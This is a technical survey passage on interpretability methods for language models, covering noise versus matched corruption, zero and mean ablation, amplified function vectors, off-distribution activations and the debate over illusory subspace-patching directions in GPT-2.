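Zhang and Nanda compared corruption by noise with corruption by matched words on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the clean MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at a time. The patching effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, two to five times as high as the peak with matched words, which hardly stood out.

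They also studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Corrupting the second "John" with noise picked out different heads in GPT-2 small than replacing it with a matched name did. One early head, which detects the repeated name and helps the model on ordinary prompts, seemed to harm it under noise.

The heads that copy the answer gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on clean prompts. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reversed the roles of the names but preserved this pattern. With noise, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism, but an intact model might also split its attention if it had no information about which name was repeated. Stronger evidence comes from restoring the heads that control this attention,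 which had a normalized patching effect of 1.04 when the name was replaced and only 0.49 with noise. Both cases restored the same kind of clean activations, so something else in the noisy run probably interfered.

Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, matched replacements gave a sharper peak than noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible, and noise when the tokens can't be aligned or no analogous word exists.

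Noise has a further drawback in few-shot prompts. Adding it to all the examples in "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →" blurs the template, the word types, the pairing and the specific words at once, though the graded corruptions in Gemma-2 showed that corrupting each of these can have very different effects. Adding noise only to "cold" and "short" still removes the information that the outputs are adjectives, along with the pairing. Noise could also disrupt the token comparison that induction heads rely on. Patching a later task head might then fail to restore the answer, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model works by copying. Changing the examples to "hot → short, tall → cold" removes the pairing without these side effects.

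### Zeros, averages and borrowed outputs

Ablation can also leave a model off-distribution. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information about the prompt that later layers need, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or put the model in a state that no training text produced.

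Zeros are especially risky because they remove more than information about the prompt. We can again split a head's output into its average, m, and a prompt-specific part, sᵢ. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps m and removes sᵢ, while resample ablation keeps m and replaces sᵢ with sⱼ from another prompt. If m has length 3 and the prompt-specific parts have a typical length of 1 and vary independently around zero, the typical change in the residual stream is

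zero ablation: √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2

mean ablation: 1

resample ablation: √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4

All three methods remove the same information about the prompt, but substituting zeros moves the residual stream about three times as far as substituting the average. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that zeroing an irrelevant component can therefore disturb relevant ones in later layers. In its experiments, a reduced model needed more components to maintain its performance when zeros replaced the rest.

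Li and Janson estimated how much of the damage comes from the replacement value by searching for the constant that caused the least damage. They used the same kind of two-name sentence in GPT-2 small and measured loss as how far the predictions moved from the intact model's. The table gives their figures for the median component.

| Replacement for the component's output | Loss with the best constant, as a share of the loss with this replacement |
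|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Output from a random prompt | 17.7% |
| Average output | 33.0% |
| Output from a matched prompt | 88.9% |

By this measure, missing information accounts for only about a ninth of the damage from zeroing a typical component. Patching from matched prompts does much better, but partly because it preserves whatever the two prompts share.

Mean ablation can also produce an activation that no ordinary prompt does. If a head's outputs lie around a ring, their average falls in the empty middle. Mean ablation can also fail to remove the task information that the researcher wants to remove. If every prompt demonstrates the same task, the average output of a function-vector head still contains that task, and an optimized constant might too. Averaging over prompts for many different tasks avoids this second problem.

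### Removing every induction head

*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan et al., 2025) used zero ablation to test whether induction heads can explain more than simple repetition. Its sequences consist of chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" is "a" in the second chunk but "b" in the third, so attending to every earlier "c" gives conflicting predictions, and the head must use the preceding context to choose between them. The experiments used four orderings of eight random tokens and repeated each ordering eight times, in shuffled order, for a total of 256 tokens. A harder version arranged the chunks into larger repeating groups.

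Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence. When Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect.

The models clearly need something that these heads provide, but the loss of copied tokens may not account for all the damage. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% when it is intact, 13% when zeros replace the induction heads' outputs and 60% when averages do. The zeros would suggest that retrieval from the prompt is worth 77 percentage points, while the averages would suggest only 30. (These figures are invented.)

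The random-head control can't rule this out, because it matches the number of heads but not the size of the disturbance. If induction heads have larger average outputs than other heads, zeroing them moves the residual stream further. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroes equal numbers of induction and random heads in each layer, so the disturbances occur at the same depths. It would be better to also choose random heads whose outputs have similar norms to those of the induction heads.

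Mean ablation would show how much of the drop remains when the later layers receive their average input. Resampling from a matched sequence would be more informative. That sequence could contain the same tokens in rearranged chunks, so that a different token comes next. If the patched model predicted that token, it would show that the heads had carried a retrieved answer, which a fall to chance can't show.

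The methods may differ little here, but we can't tell from Saanum and colleagues' main ablation or Arditi's ablation on random walks, because both set activations to zero.

A more selective experiment by Saanum and colleagues is less open to this objection. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they zeroed a single head that attends to the previous token and examined the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to select the ones from the right kind of chunk. A general disruption would probably have damaged both abilities. The result also makes the task hard to classify as pure copying, because the model has to identify the current kind of chunk before it can retrieve the right token.

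### A function vector at 25 times its strength

Injecting a vector can also push a model off-distribution, especially if the experimenter multiplies the vector first. Wessel built function vectors for the ABA and ABB rules by summing the average outputs of 29 heads in Gemma 2-2B, recorded on ten-example prompts that the model answered correctly. Wessel then multiplied each vector by a strength s and added it to the layer 12 residual stream at the last position of prompts without examples. Without the vector, accuracy on ABA was 1%.

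| Strength s | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA accuracy (%) | 2.0 | 22.0 | 55.0 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 21.5 |

As a control at strength 25, Wessel injected a random vector of the same length. Accuracy was 0% on ABA and 0.5% on ABB, so injecting a large vector in an arbitrary direction doesn't produce the behaviour.

Comparing the two rules can show whether the real vector carries a rule or merely makes the model more likely to repeat a word from the query, which a random vector can't show. At strength 25, the ABA vector gave 86.0% accuracy on ABA and the ABB vector gave 88.5% on ABB. The sum is 174.5%, well above the limit of about 100% for vectors that don't distinguish the rules.

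It is less clear that ten examples drive the model in the same way. At strength 1, the vector produced four correct answers in 200, compared with 99% accuracy with ten examples. The success at strength 25 shows that later heads can turn a strong signal in this direction into the right answer, but few-shot prompts might normally supply a much weaker signal or mostly use another route. The collapse at strength 100 shows that the vector can also disrupt the computation it is meant to trigger.

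Wessel also zeroed the induction-stage heads of the three-stage circuit while injecting the vector at strength 25. Accuracy fell to 65% on ABA but stayed at 89% on ABB. Wessel concludes that the vector largely substitutes for that stage's output. The vector can do so at strength 25, but the amplified signal may bypass heads that matter in an ordinary run.

The vector might need amplifying only because of how it is injected. The 29 heads normally write at several layers, while the injection adds everything at one. Gemma 2 also rescales each attention layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a strength of 1 may not equal the heads' usual contribution. Patching the induction heads from prompts with different words still raised ABA accuracy to 23% without amplification. That is far below 86%, but the patched activations had the strength that ten examples produce.

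### Vectors across model families

A vector that works in one model may fail in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and Hendel and colleagues' task vectors on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how often the best vector, added to a prompt without examples, reached a given share of the accuracy the model achieves when the prompt has five examples.

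| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% of model–task pairs | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

For function vectors, the search covered every layer, strengths from 0.5 to 64, and between 2 and 1,024 heads. The best settings varied widely. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half the heads in the model. This is evidence against the assumption that a few heads always encode the task.

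These figures probably overstate how well the vectors work, since the researchers report the best of many settings and each function-vector test used only 50 word pairs. But a failure doesn't show that a model lacks a task representation, because the procedure may have chosen the wrong heads or the model may need the information at several positions. A success at high strength raises the same question as Wessel's result. Evidence that GPT-J or Gemma uses a vector on few-shot prompts therefore has to come from that model, and doesn't automatically extend to others.

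### When divergence is harmless

Grant and colleagues stress that a method's conclusions aren't wrong just because its patched activations fall outside the natural range. They measured the distance between patched and natural activations for three common methods, one of which adds an average difference between two conditions. In all three, the patched activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

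Some differences have no effect on later layers. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Suppose adding a vector v to an activation h doesn't change a layer's output. The activation h + v may still never occur naturally. The same can happen when later layers use only the sign of a coordinate. Suppose that coordinate is normally +3 when another feature is high and +1 when it is low. A patch that combines the high feature with +1 creates a new pair, but the later layers treat +1 and +3 alike. A few-shot patch might similarly carry traces of the source prompt's words that no later layer uses.

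Activations that no ordinary prompt produces are harmful when they turn on a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. They calculate the average difference between class A and class B and add it to the class B inputs. Researchers make many steering vectors the same way, including the grid-minus-ring vector for random walks.

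| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Class B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Class B, second case, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both patched inputs as class A. For the second, it does so through unit 1, as it might for a natural input, but for the first it uses unit 3, which no natural input activates. From the output alone, it would seem that the experiment had found the network's usual mechanism in both cases.

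Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal of 0.9 doesn't change the answer for natural inputs, but it switches the first patched input to a third class. Testing the patch without that signal would miss the problem. (A related danger, dormant directions, arises when patching only part of an activation.)

Grant and colleagues emphasize that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Wessel's amplified vector is good evidence that later heads can use a signal for the rule, even if no prompt produces a signal that strong. But showing that examples work by strengthening the same signal requires evidence at the signal strengths that examples actually produce.

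### Checking a patched state

One check is to compare the patched activation with natural activations from the same layer and position:

relative distance = distance to the nearest natural activation ÷ typical distance between natural neighbours

A value near 1 is normal, while a value of 5 means the patch has moved the activation well outside the usual range. The natural comparison for Wessel's vector is with activations at the final position of ordinary prompts with one to ten examples. Repeating the measurement in later layers is worthwhile because a conflict between activations that are each normal on their own may first appear there.

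In small synthetic networks, Grant and colleagues found that learned interventions tended to work less well on new classes the further they moved activations from natural ones (R² = 0.73). But distance doesn't show whether a divergence is harmful. To test this, they suggest estimating the local range of natural activations from the patched activation's nearest neighbours, then isolating the part of the patched activation that lies outside that range. If adding that part to natural activations leaves the output unchanged, it is harmless to claims about the output.

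Moving the patched activation back into the natural range is a less certain test. In the small network, Grant and colleagues project the patched inputs onto the line between the two class A inputs. The effect disappears, which they take to confirm that divergence caused it. But both projections land on the average of the class A inputs, which has a sum of 0, so the effect would have disappeared whichever unit had produced it. The nearest actual activations are therefore a safer reference than their average.

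A strength sweep should include the natural strength, which a researcher can measure by recording how far the residual stream moves along the vector when the prompt has one, two, four or ten examples. The researcher can then inject those amounts into prompts without examples. If few-shot prompts work mainly by shifting the residual stream along this vector, accuracy should rise in roughly the same way in both cases. If accuracy rises only at several times the ten-example amount, the examples probably also affect accuracy in some other way.

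Finally, researchers should repeat a patch with several source prompts. Damage from a clash between one source and the target should vary from source to source, whereas the loss of task information should have a similar effect each time. Researchers can look for such clashes by using sources that show the same task with different words, and can test whether the effect depends on the task by using sources that show a different task with similar words. They should also report the results for each source separately, because an average accuracy of 50% could mean that every source does moderate harm or that half of them do none.

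## Patching a subspace: when an effective direction is not the one the model uses

A patch that replaces a whole vector can carry the task, the format and the answer together. Subspace patching replaces only part of the vector. The experimenter chooses one or more directions, copies the source activation's component along them, and leaves the rest of the target activation unchanged. For a single direction v of length 1, a source activation s and a target activation t,

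patched activation = t + (v·s − v·t) v

The dot products v·s and v·t measure how far each activation extends along v. If there are several directions at right angles to each other, the formula has one such term for each direction.

Researchers often find the direction by training. Distributed alignment search, for example, adjusts v until patching along it produces the output the experimenter expects. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a direction can change the output as intended even when the patched component plays no part in the model's normal computation.

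### An effect from two inactive coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 in the source run and −1 in the target run, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 in both runs, but it would determine the output if it changed. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate disconnected and the second dormant.

Now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along v = (1, 1)/√2. The source extends 1/√2 along v and the target −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patched activation is therefore

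(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

| What is patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only patching along the mixed direction has an effect. The patch adds part of the difference in the first coordinate to the second, which creates a state that neither prompt produces.

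Training v for a large effect favours an even mixture of the two coordinates. If v makes an angle α with the first coordinate axis, the patch changes the second coordinate by 2 cos α sin α, which is greatest at 45 degrees.

In GPT-2 small, an MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output has 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions can't affect the output. Activations can still differ between prompts along these dimensions. The output matrix can also write in any direction of the residual stream, so some hidden direction will produce whatever signal a later head responds to. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between a head that writes a signal and a head that reads it.

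### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The source prompt swaps the first two names but keeps the second sentence the same, so its answer is also "Mary". If a patch moves only the information about which name came first, the model should wrongly answer "John". As with the ABA and ABB rules, the expected answer is wrong for both prompts, so copying the source prompt's answer can't count as a success.

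In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to attend to the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the percentage of Mary's logit lead over John that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that John is ahead on average. Brackets show the share of answers that changed to "John".

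| What is patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Trained direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Connected part of the direction | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Disconnected part of the direction | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

For the MLP, the connected part is what its output matrix passes on. In the residual stream, every direction can affect at least one later component, so the researchers used the part that three of the later heads can read.

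The MLP results match the two-coordinate example. The trained direction has a sizeable effect, but patching the whole vector slightly helps the model, and most of the effect vanishes without the disconnected part. The two parts have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the even mixture that the theory predicts. The residual stream direction passes both tests. The researchers also separately calculated the direction that most affects where the later heads attend, and its cosine similarity with the residual stream direction is 0.78.

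Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, places and objects and a new template. Nor does the restriction to one direction. A set of 100 trained directions in the MLP removed 62% of the lead, but only 17% when the researchers split each direction and patched both parts independently. (In the two-coordinate example, this amounts to patching the whole vector.)

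In the most informative control, the researchers trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of Mary's lead than the direction in the real MLP did. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the effect depends on the MLP's position in the network rather than on what it has learned.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. They trained directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they kept only the connected part of each direction or patched the whole MLP activation. Successfully changing a fact at some layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores it.

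### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. Losing the effect when that part is removed would then reflect the network's geometry rather than an error.

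Their main example is a small network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. It maps an input x to the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and computes the output as twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x. The third unit carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). If the target's input is 1 and the source's is 5, patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, while patching with the connected part changes it only to 1.8. The split test would reject this correct direction because the connected part keeps just 20% of the direction's effect.

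The result of this calculation depends on the length of the connected part, which is about 0.45, whereas the patching formula is meant for a vector of length 1. If the connected part is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this calculation it removes the loss.

Even so, the example exposes a weakness in the test. The misleading direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, keeps 40% of its effect before rescaling and all of it afterwards, so the test can't distinguish it from the correct direction. This happens because only one hidden direction reaches the output, and the connected part of every direction lies along it. In GPT-2's MLP, 768 dimensions reach the output, so the test has more power there. The result with random weights doesn't rely on the test.

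A deeper disagreement is about which description is right. In the two-coordinate example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the second coordinate by 1, and patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1. One could say that the layer represents the feature twice, and that patching the whole vector does nothing because the two representations cancel. Wu and colleagues accept that a network may have several correct descriptions, with no preferred set of coordinates.

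Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this view. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of the true mechanism and that they can't rule out cancellation in any given layer. But they think it unlikely that strong features would cancel almost exactly in every MLP between two communicating heads, especially when random weights produce the same effect. They concede that the small network's coordinates are arbitrary. They consider a similar relabelling of GPT-2 less plausible because it would mix the activations of different components, such as MLPs and the residual stream, and heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs.

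The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues count how often the patched model gives the predicted answer. The MLP direction fails by that standard, because it changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that is about 92% accurate on the task. They warn that a patch can remove a large share of a logit difference while changing little. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of its lead without changing the answer.

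That warning is sound, but it doesn't apply to this experiment. Mary's average lead was about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it still leaves odds of roughly 6 or 7 to 1 in Mary's favor. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components share the signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiment on facts. Each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so training might have found a direction that only produces the source's answer. They would train each direction on many examples and test it on others.

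Wu and colleagues count a high rate of predicted answers on unseen prompts as good evidence. Makelov and colleagues also want evidence about ordinary runs, such as which components write to the direction and which read from it. Still, both groups conclude that GPT-2 doesn't represent name order in the layer 8 MLP. Their disagreement would matter most for a direction that changed most answers on new prompts but relied on its disconnected part. Neither experiment provides a clear example. The name direction worked on new sentences but changed few answers, and the fact directions changed answers but were trained and tested on the same pair.

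### Format cues and copied labels

In-context learning makes it easy to train a direction on the wrong difference. Suppose one family of few-shot prompts uses arrows and labels negative reviews "foo" and positive ones "bar", while a second family uses colons and reverses the labels. Suppose also that the model handles both by finding a similar example and copying its label.

A researcher trains a direction in an MLP so that patching from an arrow prompt into a colon prompt changes the answer for a negative review from "bar" to "foo". This direction could combine a disconnected coordinate, which is 1 for arrows and −1 for colons, with a dormant one that promotes "foo". The patch would then appear to transfer the rule "negative means foo", although the MLP doesn't contain that rule and the model normally copies.

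Testing the patch on positive reviews would expose this error. The answer would change from "foo" to "bar" if the patch moved the arrow prompt's rule, but would stay "foo" if the patch only promoted "foo".

Reversing the format would expose the cue. With the first rule written in colons and the second in arrows, the source's first coordinate is −1 and the target's is 1, so the patch produces (0, −1) and pushes the answer away from "foo". If both prompts use arrows, the patch does nothing. A direction that carried the rule would have the same effect in all these cases. (Function vectors tied to one format show that the risk isn't just theoretical.)

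A misleading direction could still pass both tests. Information about the rule may reach the MLP from earlier layers and vary along a disconnected direction, while the dormant part has the same effect as a signal that later heads use to apply the rule. This seems to happen with name order. The model would then represent the rule, and the researcher would be wrong only about where. The format cue is a bigger problem for settling the dispute between copying and inference, because it can suggest a rule where the model has none.

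Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, because earlier components at the same position cannot bypass it. This helps less with few-shot prompts, where later heads at the final position can still collect information from the examples. A direction in the residual stream may be faithful but represent only part of what the model uses.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real representation because no single component has much effect. Wu and colleagues trained directions for name order at several places in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Patching a direction in the residual stream after the layer produced the predicted answer about 70% of the time, compared with 48% for one in the combined output of the attention heads and 0% for one in any single head. Even together, the two heads that earlier work had identified stayed below 20%.

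Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads hold the information jointly. But a head with a result of 0% may still contribute on its own. Suppose the right answer leads by 3.5 logits and patching any one of four heads reduces that lead by 1. The answer would change only when all four are patched together. Reporting the logits as well would reveal these smaller contributions. The same caution applies to function vectors, which combine the outputs of many heads.

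### Principal-component patching

Training a direction requires pairs of prompts. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, avoid writing a corrupted prompt by editing the model's activations directly. Their main experiments use Mistral-7B and film reviews, with 16 examples per prompt and arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". The procedure, called principal-component patching, works as follows:

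1. Record the hidden states in each layer and apply PCA, keeping the top three directions by default.
2. Convert each direction into scores for words in the vocabulary, and choose one that favours words related to the task. The best match was in layer 15, where one component favoured words such as "negative", "unhappy" and "harsh".
3. Shift the original activations along the chosen component to create an artificial corrupted state.
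4. Replace one head's activation at a time with its shifted version, and measure the percentage change in the correct label's logit.
5. Average the changes over 100 prompts. A head counts as important if the patch lowers the logit by more than 1%.

Sun and colleagues report that about 5% of heads have a significant effect, mostly in the middle layers. The strongest lowered the correct label's logit by 6%. (They also apply the figure of 5% to the 32 heads that they later fine-tuned, but 32 of 1,024 is about 3%.)

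The score makes the exact share hard to interpret. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but changes every percentage, so a 1% threshold has no fixed meaning. If one label's logit falls from 15 to 14.1, that is a 6% drop, but if the other label's logit also falls by 0.9, the model's preference between the labels hasn't changed. The difference between the two labels' logits would be a better measure.

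Two controls support the choice of heads. When Sun and colleagues replaced the heads' activations with averages, starting with the most important heads, accuracy dropped from 100% to about 25%, while removing heads in random order changed it by at most a few percentage points. But the averages came from the shifted states, so the replacement may have added misleading information as well as removed useful information. Guessing between two labels would give 50%, so 25% accuracy means the model often chose the opposite label or gave some other answer.

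The second control changes the heads' attention directly, without using the component. The important heads attend to the labels in the examples, especially those whose class matches the query. Sun and colleagues swapped these heads' attention between the two classes of label. Swapping it in 20 heads reduced accuracy from near 100% to 11%. When they swapped attention to random text instead, accuracy was 99%. In Llama-3-8B, swapping attention between the label classes in 18 heads gave 50% accuracy, about chance.

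Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads apply an input-to-label mapping that the model has abstracted from the examples. Copying would explain the result of the attention swap just as well. A head that finds examples of the query's class and copies their label would usually choose the wrong label after the swap, as Mistral-7B did. Gao and Gao, who used prompts with similar labels, interpret this kind of attention as induction.

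The component's words don't reveal a mapping either, since "negative" and "harsh" describe a review's class, not its link to "foo" or "bar". When Sun and colleagues shifted the hidden states towards the negative component, the negative label's logit rose steadily and the positive label's fell. That would also happen if the component represented only the query's sentiment and later heads used it to find an example to copy. The task-related words didn't appear in prompts without examples, so the examples matter, but they might only make sentiment more prominent.

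These controls don't directly test for the illusion. The paper doesn't report a split into connected and disconnected parts or a comparison with a random direction of the same size. However, PCA is less likely than training to produce a misleading mixture. In the two-coordinate example, the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) vary only along the first coordinate, so PCA would return that coordinate, and patching along it would have no effect.

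The size of the shift is a separate risk. Ordinary subspace patching moves an activation only as far as the source activation's value along the direction, but an artificial shift can move it further, as with Wessel's amplified function vector.

In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) analyse separability and alignment as distinct factors in few-shot classification. The distinction is useful here because a component that separates positive from negative reviews doesn't necessarily determine the label.

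### Testing a direction

Several checks can narrow down what a direction does. The first three test for the illusion, and the others guard against accidental cues, unrealistic shifts and overlooked distributed representations.

1. Patch the whole component between the same prompts. If the direction works and the whole component doesn't, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation, though cancelling signals could give the same result.
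2. Split the direction into its connected and disconnected parts, rescale each to length 1 and patch them separately. In the residual stream, this requires naming the later heads whose inputs define "connected".
3. Train a direction in a copy of the component with random weights. If it works as well as the original, the effect doesn't depend on anything the component has learned.
4. Test on new words, queries and formats, including prompts in which the format and the task point to different answers. Success here rules out many accidental cues, but GPT-2's name direction shows that it doesn't rule out the illusion.
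5. Compare an artificial shift with a real prompt pair. For principal-component patching, the corrupted prompt could exchange "foo" and "bar" in every example while leaving the query unchanged. A component that carried only the query's sentiment would change little between these prompts, while one that carried the mapping should change.
6. If single heads have little effect, train a direction across all of them and leave out one at a time. Wu and colleagues used this method to find the heads that contributed most to the name-order signal.

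Ablation can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the direction. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* also uses subspaces to choose heads, but then tests them with ablations and altered inputs. A researcher who finds a direction for a task could similarly run ordinary few-shot prompts with the heads that write to it removed, and check whether the model loses the task or only the ability to copy a label.
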